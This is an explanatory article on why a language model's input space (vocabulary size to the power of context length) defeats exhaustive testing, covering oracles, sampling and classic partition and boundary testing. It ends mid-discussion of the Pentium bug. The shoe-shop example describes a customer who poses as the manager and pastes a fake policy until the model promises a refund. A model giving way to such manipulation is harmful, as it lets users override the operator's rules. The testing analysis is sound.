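# The number of possible inputs to a language model, and what testing can show about the ones never tried

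## What a language model reads, and what testing it means

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one, as do many coding assistants and customer-service tools. Before a company releases a model, its staff test it by sending it prompts and noting what goes wrong in the responses. However many prompts they try, users will later send others. Software engineers have long had to judge how a program will handle untried inputs from the ones they have tried, and people have long relied on programs tested on only a small fraction of their possible inputs. The problem is harder to think about with language models because they accept any text and nobody has written down in full what a right answer looks like.

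### Tokens, vocabulary and context length

A language model works on neither letters nor words. A separate piece of software, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The company's programming guide, OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, works through the sentence "tiktoken is great!", which the tokenizer for the model GPT-4o cuts into six tokens:

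t / ikt / oken / is / great / !

The spaces before "is" and "great" belong to those two tokens. Each token has a number, and the model receives the list 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212, 0. An older OpenAI tokenizer also splits the sentence into six tokens, but it cuts the first word into "t", "ik" and "token". Even "red", "Red" and "red" with a space before it can all be different tokens, so two messages that a person would call the same may be different inputs to the model.

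The vocabulary is the complete list of tokens that a model can read, and its size is usually written V. Most current open models use a vocabulary built by starting with the 256 possible values of a byte (the unit in which computers store text) and repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. Any text is a string of bytes, so every text has an encoding, as *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) points out. Even gibberish is therefore a valid input. The same paper gives vocabulary sizes of about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 (2019), 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3 and 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3. A reasonable round figure for a current model is 200,000.

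The context length, n, is the greatest number of tokens a model can process at once. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a context length of 400,000 tokens, with 272,000 for the input and the rest for the output. At OpenAI's rough rate of 75 English words to 100 tokens, the input can hold about 200,000 words, the length of a long novel. The operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any attached documents and the user's latest message together count as one input. Asking the same question at the start of a conversation and again forty messages later therefore gives the model two different inputs.

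### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Given an input, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", and spread the remainder over thousands of other tokens. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a marker for the end of the answer or the answer reaches a length limit.

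If the software always picks the most probable token, identical inputs give identical answers. The resulting prose tends to be dull and repetitive, so most systems draw the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw by raising each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescaling the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. If the odds of "participants" against "women" are 8 to 6, they rise to 64 to 36 at a temperature of 0.5 and fall to about 1.15 to 1 at a temperature of 2.

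An answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred of these draws, and an early one can change everything after it. So a prompt fixes a probability for each possible answer, and trying it once shows only one of those answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the term elicitation probability for the chance that one sampled answer to a fixed prompt shows a given behaviour. They found that many prompts have elicitation probabilities below 1% but above zero, and that this held even for requests for dangerous information that the model refused nearly every time. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) points out that any guarantee about a language model has to cover this randomness and name the model version, since an update can change the behaviour.

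### Tests, oracles and the failure set

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, break a test into an input, the program under test, the output, and a test oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. Their running example is a small function that reports whether a year is a leap year. If it returns "false" for 1900, the tester needs to know that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400 to see that the result is right. That rule is easy to find, but for most programs nobody knows the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define an ideal oracle that always gives the right verdict, but concede that it is out of reach in all but the most trivial cases. When no specification or automatic check is good enough, a person has to judge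 the output.

Testing a language model usually requires judgment, because no formula settles questions such as whether a reply to an angry customer was acceptable. A person can read the reply and judge it, or the tester can use a second language model, which is cheaper. In the testing tool *ASTRAL* (2025), a grading model labels each answer safe, unsafe or unknown and gives a reason. Because answers vary from run to run, some oracles judge a batch of runs of the same test together. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) calls these aggregated oracles, and calls those that judge a single run atomic oracles.

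An oracle can make two kinds of mistake, which *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the miss, where a bad output passes, and the false alarm, where a good one fails. In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) call an oracle sound if it passes only correct results, and so has no misses, and complete if it passes every correct result, and so has no false alarms. Completeness alone is of little use, since an oracle that passes everything is complete. People who say that a program at least works on the tests they ran are assuming that their oracle is sound, but Staats and colleagues note that oracles are rarely sound in practice.

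The choice of oracle can reverse a comparison between two models. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports on 9,000 answers from each of several models to the same 90 prompts. If incoherent text counts as a failure, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS fails 6.1% of the time and Google's Gemma hardly ever does. But Gemma does much worse than GPT-OSS, failing 14.1% of the time, when failure means answering a prompt it should have refused.

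Given an oracle, a system's failure set is the set of inputs on which it does what it should not. For the leap-year function, this is a definite list of years, ideally empty. For a language model that samples its answers, a tester must also decide how often a prompt has to produce a bad answer to belong in the set. The model gives almost every token at least some tiny probability, so unless the software cuts off the improbable ones, nearly any prompt could in principle lead to nearly any answer. If one conceivable bad answer were enough, the set would include nearly every prompt. The tester might instead include only prompts that produce a bad answer more than once in a thousand tries. Jones and colleagues use a similar threshold when they measure how common bad prompts are. The right threshold depends on how much harm one bad answer does.

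Exhaustive testing means running a system on every input it can accept. The glossary definition from the ISTQB, a body that certifies software testers, also includes every combination of inputs and preconditions, as quoted by a commenter in Stack Exchange's *Timeline for Definition of complete testing*. This is physically impossible for a language model, but even running every input a thousand times would only produce transcripts, without showing which outputs were acceptable. Judging them requires an oracle, and an oracle that passes everything would give the model a perfect record. A shortage of good judges would be a problem even for a model with only a hundred possible inputs.

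### Three questions about failure

People who ask whether a tested model is safe may want to know how often it will fail in use, whether any input makes it fail, or whether someone looking for such an input will find one. Evidence that answers one of these questions can be useless for another.

A shoe shop might use a language model to answer customer messages. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, and the model must never promise a refund after that. The oracle here is simple, since a clerk can compare the order date with the promise.

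The shop's accountant cares about how often the model gets this wrong. Suppose a million messages arrive each month and one reply in 50,000 contains a forbidden promise. Multiplying the number of messages by the failure probability gives an expected 20 failures a month, and the shop can set money aside for them. A trial run with 1,000 ordinary messages would have had only about a 2% chance of producing even one failure. Real systems have the same problem on a larger scale. Jones and colleagues contrast evaluations of hundreds to thousands of prompts with the billions that models in use process daily. The rate of one in 50,000 also depends on who the shop's customers are and what they tend to write, so it could be quite different during the January sales, when other customers ask other questions.

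An average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. The 20 bad promises might be scattered at random, or they might all go to people who ask about one particular boot and get the wrong answer every time. Similarly, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compared 34 models and found the worst errors concentrated in a small set of questions, one of which all 34 answered wrongly.

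The shop's lawyer might ask for something stronger, namely that no message whatever can extract a forbidden promise. This is a claim about whether the failure set is empty, and it behaves differently from a claim about rates. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, work out the difference for aircraft software. Let p be the probability that the software has no relevant fault at all, and q the chance that it fails on any one use if it does have a fault. The probability that it gets through k uses without failing is then

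p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^k

The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of uses grows, while the first stays the same. Suppose one program has a 90% chance of being faultless and otherwise fails once in 1,000 uses, while another certainly has a fault and fails once in 10,000 uses. The first program's overall chance of failing on a given use is 10% of one in 1,000, or one in 10,000, the same as the second's. Over 10,000 uses, however, the first has about a 90% chance of never failing and the second about 37%. More recent work on software reliability, such as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), also assigns a separate probability to a program being free of faults. One failure shows that a program has a fault, but even after a long run without failures, an input that would make it fail may not have come up yet.

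The customer whose boots are 45 days old tries to find a message that works rather than writing a typical one. He rewords his request, claims to be the manager, pastes in an invented returns policy and keeps whatever seems to help. Because answers vary, he can also resend the same message. If it works once in 1,000 tries on average, 3,000 tries give him a 95% chance of at least one success. If he posts the winning message on a forum, others will copy it, and the accountant's figure of one in 50,000 will no longer hold.

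The shop would learn little about its ordinary traffic from his success. *Where World Models Break* (2026) describes a systematic search for failing inputs in another kind of AI system, one that predicts how a simulated environment will develop, and states that the failures it collected are not an estimate of how common failures are in use. A failing input can also exist without anyone finding it. If the model breaks the refund rule only when a message contains one particular run of twelve nonsense tokens, the lawyer's guarantee is false, but the accountant may never see a bad promise and the man with the boots may give up before he finds those tokens. Proving that the failure set is empty would settle all three questions, which is why such a proof would be so valuable.

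Exhaustive testing, with a sound oracle and a pass threshold for the sampled answers, would in principle deliver that proof. It is infeasible for a language model because the number of possible inputs is about V^n, where V is the vocabulary size and n is the number of tokens in the context. The size of that number does not explain everything testers cannot promise about language models, since a program that multiplies two numbers also accepts far more inputs than anyone could ever run, and people still trust it to calculate their bank balances.

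## Counting the possible inputs, and where exhaustive testing stops

### From one token to a million

If a model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each position in an input can hold any of them, so there are 200,000 × 200,000, or 40 billion, possible inputs of two tokens. Each additional token multiplies the total by 200,000. In general, a vocabulary of V tokens allows V^n possible inputs of n tokens.

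| Tokens (n) | Possible inputs (V^n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 4 × 10^10 |
| 3 | 8 × 10^15 |
| 16 | 6.6 × 10^84 |
| 1,000 | about 10^5,301 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10^5,301,030 |

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. The number of possible fifteen-token inputs, 3.3 × 10^79, is just short of that, and the number of possible sixteen-token inputs, each about twelve English words long, exceeds it. The last number in the table has more than five million digits and would fill nearly 1,800 pages at 3,000 digits to a page.

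The table counts only inputs of exactly n tokens, and a model also accepts shorter ones. The total for every length from one token up to n is

V + V^2 + … + V^n ≈ V^n × V/(V − 1)

For V = 200,000 the last factor is 1.000005, so all the shorter inputs together add about 0.0005%, and nearly all possible inputs fill the context completely. Almost nobody sends an input that long, and testing with them is expensive. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification page for the company's flagship model, the model takes up to 922,000 input tokens, and prompts above 272,000 tokens cost double the usual $10 per million. One run with a full input costs about $18, excluding output, so a million dollars buys about 54,000 of them.

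Context length affects the count much more than vocabulary size does. Doubling the context length n squares the count, which doubles its number of digits. Doubling the vocabulary size V multiplies the count by 2^n, which adds only about 0.3n digits. At a million tokens, doubling the context length adds 5.3 million digits, while doubling the vocabulary adds about 301,000.

Vocabularies have grown slowly. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists vocabulary sizes for several families of open models, and they hardly vary within a family. Meta's OPT models of 2022 range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but all use the same 50,272 tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, with 201,088 tokens, come closest to the running example of 200,000. Alibaba's Qwen 3 has about 152,000, according to *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026).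 Meta went from 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 to 128,000 in Llama 3. For the same context length, this fourfold increase gives the number of possible inputs only 13% more digits.

Context lengths have grown much faster. In November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 with a context of 200,000 tokens. Ten weeks later it released Claude Opus 4.6, for which it lists a context of one million. A context five times as long raises the number of possible inputs to the fifth power. With the example vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, that number grows from about 1.06 million digits to 5.3 million.

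A million tokens is now the usual limit for large models. All four of the latest models in Anthropic's *Models overview* have this limit. Google gives an input limit of 1,048,576 tokens (2^20) for the text models in its Gemini 3 series, and AI Toolbox's *Gemini context window token limits 2026* (2026) lists the same figure for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. Smaller models can have lower limits, such as the 262,144 tokens listed in Google's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT*.

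Developers of open models publish the vocabulary size and context length, so anyone can calculate the number of possible inputs exactly. NVIDIA's configuration file for DeepSeek V4, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens and a context of 1,048,576 tokens, which DeepSeek's own model card rounds to a million. This gives about 10^5,360,000 possible inputs. For GLM-5.2, from another Chinese developer, Z.ai, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists the same context length and a vocabulary of 154,880 tokens, which gives about 10^5,442,000.

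Contexts may well grow further. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* notes that a million tokens can hold ten copies of the first Harry Potter book, and considers what models could do with a context of 10 billion. The number of possible inputs would then have 53 billion digits.

### Which of these inputs can occur

The number of possible prompts is finite, because the vocabulary and the context both have fixed sizes, so testing all of them is possible in principle. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) defines the input space in the same way, as all sequences up to a fixed length over a finite vocabulary, and then tests billions of pairs of prompts to see whether any pair leaves a model in the same internal state.

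V^n counts sequences of tokens, and many of these sequences spell the same text. The word "the" can be a single token, "th" and "e", "t" and "he", or three separate letters. A text of L characters has L − 1 gaps, and a token may or may not end at each one, so there are up to 2^(L−1) ways to split the text. The real number is smaller because the vocabulary does not contain every possible piece.

A tokenizer normally splits the same text the same way every time. Someone typing into a chat window can therefore reach only one of the possible splits of each text, while someone running an open model on their own computer can give it any list of token numbers. Some tokens do not normally come from typed text. For example, DeepSeek V4 has a dedicated token for its tool-call format, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*. The software around a model usually inserts such tokens and stops users from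 typing them.

The exact number of sequences this rules out is hard to calculate, but a minimum for the number that remain is easy to find. An English keyboard can type 95 different characters, counting the space. The usual tokenizers start from single bytes and only merge them, so 1,000 of these characters never take more than 1,000 tokens. This means at least 95^1,000 different texts, or more than 10^1,977, fit into 1,000 tokens, and a person with a chat window can send any of them.

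Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, but information theory gives a way to estimate how many are not. It starts with how uncertain a reader who has seen the text so far would be about the next token, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among 2^h equally likely options has h bits. If the next token has h bits of uncertainty on average, a typical text of n tokens has a probability of about 2^(−hn). The probabilities of all the typical texts add up to nearly one, so there must be about 2^(hn) of them.

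A token chosen uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries 17.6 bits of information, but a token of English text carries far fewer. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that printed English carries between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters, so h is roughly between 2.4 and 5.2 bits per token.

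Taking h as 3 is like assuming that eight continuations are equally likely at every step. That gives 2^3,000, or about 10^903, ordinary texts of 1,000 tokens. The count would be about 10^602 if h were 2 and about 10^1,505 if h were 5. At h = 3, only one in 10^4,398 of the possible sequences is ordinary text, but there are still far too many ordinary texts to test them all. Even at a length of 89 tokens, which is fewer than 70 words, there are more possible ordinary texts than atoms in the universe.

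This estimate doesn't depend on the tokenizer, because it measures the uncertainty of the text itself. On Croatian text, Gemma 3 uses 0.314 tokens per character, while the tokenizer developed in *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* uses 0.242. The second tokenizer splits the same sentences into 23% fewer tokens, so each token carries more bits and h times n stays the same. V^n, however, changes with every new tokenizer, even for the same text.

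Exhaustive testing is more feasible for very short messages. At 3 bits per token, there are about a billion ordinary messages of ten tokens, and a computer that ran a million a second would finish them in 18 minutes. This count is somewhat low, because the first few tokens of a text are harder to guess than later ones. It also leaves out less typical messages, such as those with spelling mistakes, bits of computer code or lists of order numbers, and a shop receives many of these. The accountant wants to know how often the model fails in ordinary use and can mostly ignore random strings of tokens, but the lawyer has to consider them because anyone can send them to the model.

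Real inputs also tend to be much longer than the messages people type, because the model processes the whole conversation again with every new message. Earlier turns take up part of the same context, so they don't increase V^n, but even an exchange of one-line messages soon produces inputs of thousands of tokens. Because the model's replies are sampled randomly, two customers who type the same words will usually give it different inputs by their second message.

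Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can become part of later inputs. According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek V4 keeps all its earlier reasoning in the context when it works with tools, even after the user sends a new message. Without tools, it drops the old reasoning at each new message. Tools also add text that neither the operator nor the user wrote. GPT-6 Astra can search the web, search files and run code, and the results go into its context. If it looks up the shoe shop's delivery times on Monday and again on Tuesday, and the courier has edited its website in between, the same question gives a different input.

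Images add inputs that V^n does not count, because a model usually turns a picture into lists of numbers instead of choosing tokens from its vocabulary. A colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million values, each between 0 and 255. There are therefore 256^3,000,000 such pictures, or about 10^7,224,720, which is more than the number of possible texts of a million tokens. Most would look like static, and the software may shrink a picture before the model sees it, so many different pictures can become the same input. But a request can contain more than one picture. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* sets the limit at 600 images or PDF pages.

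### What a testing budget covers

Suppose a tester could run a model a million times a second. The table shows how long it would take to try every sequence of a given length once.

| Tokens | Sequences | Time at a million runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 0.2 seconds |
| 2 | 4 × 10^10 | 11 hours |
| 3 | 8 × 10^15 | about 250 years |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^21 | about 50 million years |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10^26 | about 10 trillion years |

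Real testers work far more slowly. OpenAI limits customers in its highest standard tier for GPT-6 Astra to 15,000 requests a minute, or 250 a second. At that speed, testing every single token would take 13 minutes, every pair five years, and every triple a million years.

Faster machines would hardly help. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible sequences by 200,000, so in the same time, a computer a billion times faster could test all sequences of a length less than two tokens greater. If every atom in the observable universe had run one test per nanosecond since the Big Bang, together they would have tested every sequence of 20 tokens, or about 15 words.

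Restricting the tests to ordinary text makes it possible to cover longer messages in the same time. The 250 years needed to run every three-token input would be enough to run every ordinary message of about 17 tokens, again at 3 bits per token. That is long enough for a question to a shop, but far shorter than a conversation.

These times also assume one run per input, which is not enough when the model samples its answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, including one for help writing a deceptive email to get people's banking details. They first had each model answer each request once, always choosing the most probable token. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request and used a grading model to classify them as harmful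 or not.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, which did best, it rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. To catch failures this rare, a tester would have to repeat every input thousands of times. Testing all pairs of tokens would take nearly 13 years instead of 11 hours if each pair were run 10,000 times.

Testing every token on its own is still practical, and it has turned out to be useful. A developer may build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the first collection gets its own token, but if it hardly ever occurs in the second, the model never learns how to handle it. Researchers call these under-trained tokens, or glitch tokens. The best-known example, "SolidGoldMagikarp", was the name of a Reddit user. When people asked OpenAI's models to repeat it in early 2023,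 they got unrelated words or evasive replies.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes an automatic way to find such tokens. The method first examines the numbers that a model stores for each token in its vocabulary, because tokens that received little training have recognisable values. It then prompts the model to repeat the most suspicious tokens. The first step covers the whole vocabulary without running any prompts, so only a small fraction of the tokens need testing.

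A tester could also skip the first step and ask the model to repeat each of the 200,000 tokens, one per prompt. With a 20-token prompt, a 5-token answer and no reasoning, this would cost about $90 at GPT-6 Astra's prices. Testing all pairs of tokens this way would cost about $18 million, and testing all triples about $3.6 trillion.

Testing whether a model can repeat each single token takes hardly any judgment, since the right answer is the token itself and a line of code can check the match. But the results apply only to the one sentence used to ask for the repetition. A model may repeat a token perfectly and still make a mistake when the same token appears in a customer's complaint.

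Trying the whole vocabulary can work even on a long input if the search can handle one position at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues use this to recover a hidden prompt from the internal states a model computed while processing it. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so their algorithm tries first tokens until one reproduces the recorded state, keeps it, and moves on to the second position. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 200,000, this takes at most 200 million trials, while a search through whole prompts could take 10^5,301.

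A tester looking for failures has no recorded states to compare with. If the refund rule breaks only when twelve particular tokens appear together, getting the first one right may not change the answer. If it doesn't, the tester has no reason to keep that token and has to try combinations.

The shoe shop could avoid the problem by accepting fewer inputs. If it replaced the text box with twelve buttons, each starting a new conversation with a fixed message, its staff could test each message thousands of times. Researchers have similarly tested tiny transformers (the type of network behind language models) on every input they accept. The drawback of the buttons is that customers with unusual questions would have to telephone. Limiting message length would inconvenience customers less, but even a 500-token limit would allow about 10^2,650 possible messages, which is too many to test.

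### Test sets and daily traffic

Most test sets are much smaller than the tester's budget would allow. StrongREJECT has 313 requests, which is a typical size. Jones and colleagues used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast what would happen in simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

Actual deployments are larger still. Angell and colleagues cite a 2025 report in The Verge that ChatGPT received more than 2 billion prompts a day, or about 23,000 a second. In a very large recent study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to see whether they could predict how often a new model would misbehave. At the rate reported in 2025, ChatGPT receives that many prompts in about a minute.

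| Set of prompts or conversations | Size | Time in which ChatGPT receives as many prompts |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT requests, used by Angell and colleagues | 313 | 0.014 seconds |
| Largest evaluation set in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.04 seconds |
| Largest simulated deployment in the same forecasts | 90,000 | 4 seconds |
| Conversations analysed by Williams and colleagues | 1.3 million | about a minute |

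If one prompt in a million leads to a harmful answer, a service that receives 2 billion prompts a day produces about 2,000 harmful answers, and a test with 1,000 prompts from the same traffic will almost certainly show none. But developers fill most test sets with prompts they expect to cause trouble, not ordinary traffic, so a few hundred can reveal more than the same number of everyday questions. For the same reason, Williams and colleagues warn that the results may be a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves in normal use.

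Two billion prompts a day is very little traffic compared with V^n. In a hundred years it would add up to 7.3 × 10^13 prompts, which is less than 1% of the number of three-token sequences. Almost every input that testers never try is therefore one that no user will ever send. The accountant at the shoe shop has to worry about the difference between the test set and the shop's traffic. Doubling the model's context length would square the number of possible inputs, but the accountant's expected losses would not change if customers went on writing the same messages and the model went on answering them in the same way. The lawyer's guarantee would also have to cover all the new inputs, and the man with the 45-day-old boots could try any of them.

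## How equivalence classes make ordinary programs testable

### A multiplier that nobody could test in full

Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, illustrates the limits of exhaustive testing with a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers in a machine at his university in Eindhoven. Each integer can take 2^27 values, so there are 2^54 possible multiplications (about 1.8 × 10^16). Each one took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years.

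A processor that performs a billion multiplications a second would finish the same test in about seven months. But current processors multiply 64-bit integers, and testing all 2^128 possible pairs at that speed would take about 10^22 years.

Dijkstra points out that the multiplier would perform almost none of these multiplications in its lifetime. Its users still need all of them to be right, because nobody knows in advance which ones will come up. Someone who writes "price times quantity" into a program relies on getting the correct product for any price and quantity.

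Testing a sample of pairs did not satisfy him, because the sample might miss whole classes of critical multiplications. He concluded that nobody can convincingly show a mechanism to be correct by treating it as a black box and looking only at its inputs and outputs. The tester has to use its structure. Many multipliers, for example, work like long multiplication on paper and repeat one small adding unit hundreds of times. That unit takes in three bits, so eight tests cover it completely, and the tester must then check how the copies connect.

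Dijkstra applied the same reasoning to programs. If a program has N components and each is correct with probability p, the probability that the whole program is correct is about p^N. For 1,000 components, each with a 99.9% chance of being correct, that is 37%. He wrote that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

### Classes of interchangeable inputs

Testers usually exploit structure by grouping inputs. An equivalence class is a group of inputs that a tester treats as interchangeable and so lets one represent the rest. A partition divides the input space into such classes, with each input in exactly one. The tester then runs one or a few inputs from each class.

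One test can stand for a whole class only if every input in the class fails or none does. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) calls such a class homogeneous. *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (Weyuker and Ostrand, 1980) had introduced the same idea as the "revealing subdomain".

Both built on *Toward a theory of test data selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975), which proved that properly chosen tests can show the absence of errors. The proof requires the rule for choosing tests, such as "at least one order under $100 and one over", to be reliable and valid. A rule is reliable if all sets of tests that follow it give the same verdict, and valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one of those sets exposes it.

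Suppose a rule is both reliable and valid, and a program passes one set of tests that follows it. Because the rule is reliable, the program would also pass every other such set. Because the rule is valid, a program with an error would fail at least one such set, so this program has no error.

This does not quite contradict Dijkstra, because showing that the rule is reliable requires an argument about the program, not tests alone. *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* (Ostrand and Balcer, 1988) reports that Weyuker and Ostrand recognised that showing a class to be homogeneous and then running one of its inputs successfully amounts to proving the program correct for the whole class. Such proofs are often out of reach, so they also defined a weaker property, which a class has if a particular suspected error affects either all of its inputs or none.

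### From a specification to boundary tests

Suppose the shoe shop charges $4 to ship a parcel of up to 2,000 grams and $7 for a heavier one. Orders of $100 or more ship free, and the courier accepts nothing over 30,000 grams. A small function in the shop's software takes the weight in grams and the order value in cents, and returns the fee. It should report an error if the weight is below 1 or above 30,000, or if the order value is negative.

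Each of the two inputs is a 32-bit integer, so there are 2^64 possible pairs, or about 1.8 × 10^19. Testing them all at a million pairs a second would take about 585,000 years. But the shop's rules divide all the pairs into six classes.

| Weight in grams | Order value in cents | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2,000 | 0 to 9,999 | $4 |
| 2,001 to 30,000 | 0 to 9,999 | $7 |
| 1 to 30,000 | 10,000 or more | free |
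| 0 or less | any | error |
| more than 30,000 | any | error |
| 1 to 30,000 | negative | error |

A programmer writes the function like this:

```
if weight < 1 or weight > 30000 or value < 0: error
else if value > 10000: fee = 0
else if weight <= 2000: fee = 4
else: fee = 7
```

The tester picks one ordinary input from each class, such as a 1,000-gram parcel with a $50 order and the same parcel with a $150 order. All six tests pass. But the second line has "greater than" where it needs "greater than or equal to", so a customer who spends exactly $100 has to pay for shipping. The class of free orders is not homogeneous, because about one input in two billion fails and the rest pass.

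The standard remedy is boundary testing, in which the tester adds inputs on both sides of every limit. In this example, those are weights of 0, 1, 2,000, 2,001, 30,000 and 30,001 grams with a $50 order, and order values of −1, 0, 9,999 and 10,000 cents with a 1,000-gram parcel. The last of these ten tests exposes the mistake. Programmers often confuse "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", or start counting at 0 instead of 1. These errors typically move a limit by one and don't affect inputs further away.

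Only about one in 600 trillion of the 2^64 pairs triggers this error, so a tester who drew pairs at random would almost certainly never find it. The shop's customers probably would, since many people who see an offer of free shipping on orders of $100 or more will try to spend exactly $100.

### Classes from the program's own branches

A specification leaves out much of what happens inside a program. Ostrand and Balcer give the example of a program that sorts lists. From experience, a tester might make separate classes for lists with no items, with one, with 2 to 100, and with more than 100. The tester groups lengths from 2 to 100 in the belief that any of them is as good a test as any other. If the tester then learns that the program reserves memory in blocks of 256, a number the specification would not have suggested, it makes sense to add classes for lists shorter than 256, exactly 256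 and longer.

The code also divides the inputs, because every "if" sends some of them one way and the rest another. All inputs that follow the same path, meaning the same complete route through the program, form a class. Böhme and Paul, in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, mention a branch that runs only when a variable equals 780234. Suppose the shipping function contains such a branch, which sets the fee to $999 when the order value is exactly 780,234 cents.

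The six classes from the specification put this order with all the other free ones, and none of the boundary tests use a value close to it. A random 32-bit value has a one in 4.3 billion chance of hitting it, so a million random tests would have only about a 0.02% chance of finding the branch.

Symbolic execution finds it almost at once. A tool for this purpose runs the function with two unknowns, w for the weight and v for the order value, in place of actual numbers. At each branch it follows both directions and records the condition for each. When it reaches the end of a path, it passes the recorded conditions to a constraint solver, a program that looks for numbers satisfying all of them. For the shipping function, with the stray branch placed right after the error check, it might produce these five tests:

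| Conditions for the path | Numbers from the solver | Fee returned | Correct fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| w or v outside the permitted limits | w = 0, v = 0 | error | error |
| both permitted, v = 780,234 | w = 1, v = 780,234 | $999 | free |
| both permitted, v > 10,000, v ≠ 780,234 | w = 1, v = 10,001 | free | free |
| both permitted, v ≤ 10,000, w ≤ 2,000 | w = 1, v = 0 | $4 | $4 |
| both permitted, v ≤ 10,000, w > 2,000 | w = 2,001, v = 0 | $7 | $7 |

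The second test reveals the stray branch if someone compares the result with the shop's rules. None of the five tests catches the mistake at exactly $100, because the solver had no reason to choose 10,000 over any other permitted value. Goodenough and Gerhart had already shown by example that testing every path is usually not enough. Rapps and Weyuker (1985), in *Selecting Software Test Data Using Data Flow Information*, likewise argue that the order in which instructions run is not enough information for choosing tests. They also connect each place where a variable receives a value with the places where the program uses that value.

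Classes based on the code can also miss logic that the programmer left out. If the programmer had forgotten free shipping, the function would have no branch for it, and no path would point to the omission. Hamlet and Taylor describe missing logic as the most common programming mistake and consider classes based on the specification particularly good at detecting it.

Weyuker and Ostrand therefore combine the specification and the code. They group inputs by how the program should treat them and by how it does treat them, then use the overlaps as test classes. In the shipping function, one overlap contains orders that should ship free but follow the path with the $4 fee. This overlap requires v ≥ 10,000 from the specification and v ≤ 10,000 from the code, so the solver can only return 10,000.

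If the solver could show that every such mismatched overlap was empty, that would prove the function correct, and nobody would need to test it. Hamlet and Taylor prove a general version of this and conclude that perfectly homogeneous classes are really a technique of proof. Testing one order that should ship free shows only that this order does, not whether another order falls into the overlap where the program charges $4.

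Larger programs have more paths and harder conditions. Thirty independent yes-or-no branches in a row give about a billion paths, and loops can add many more. The solver may also fail to find numbers for a path. For example, a branch may run only when a cryptographic hash of the input (a scrambled summary that is very hard to reverse) equals a stored value. The tool can write down that condition but is very unlikely to solve it.

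### Three conditions, and the Pentium division bug

The shipping function is easy to test because a tester can divide its inputs into classes that meet three conditions. There are few classes, the tester can tell which class an input belongs to without running the function, and each class is homogeneous once the limits and the stray value have their own classes.

Any two of these conditions are easy to meet together. If every input forms its own class, all classes are homogeneous and membership is obvious, but there are 2^64 classes, too many to test. If all inputs form a single class, membership is obvious, but a single failing input makes the class mixed. If the failing inputs form one class and the passing inputs another, there are only two classes and both are homogeneous, but the tester has to run an input to find out which class it belongs to.

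Intel's original Pentium processor, released in 1993, shows how much the choice of classes matters. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, noticed that his Pentium got some divisions wrong. The chip gave about 1.33374 for 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, but the correct answer is about 1.33382.

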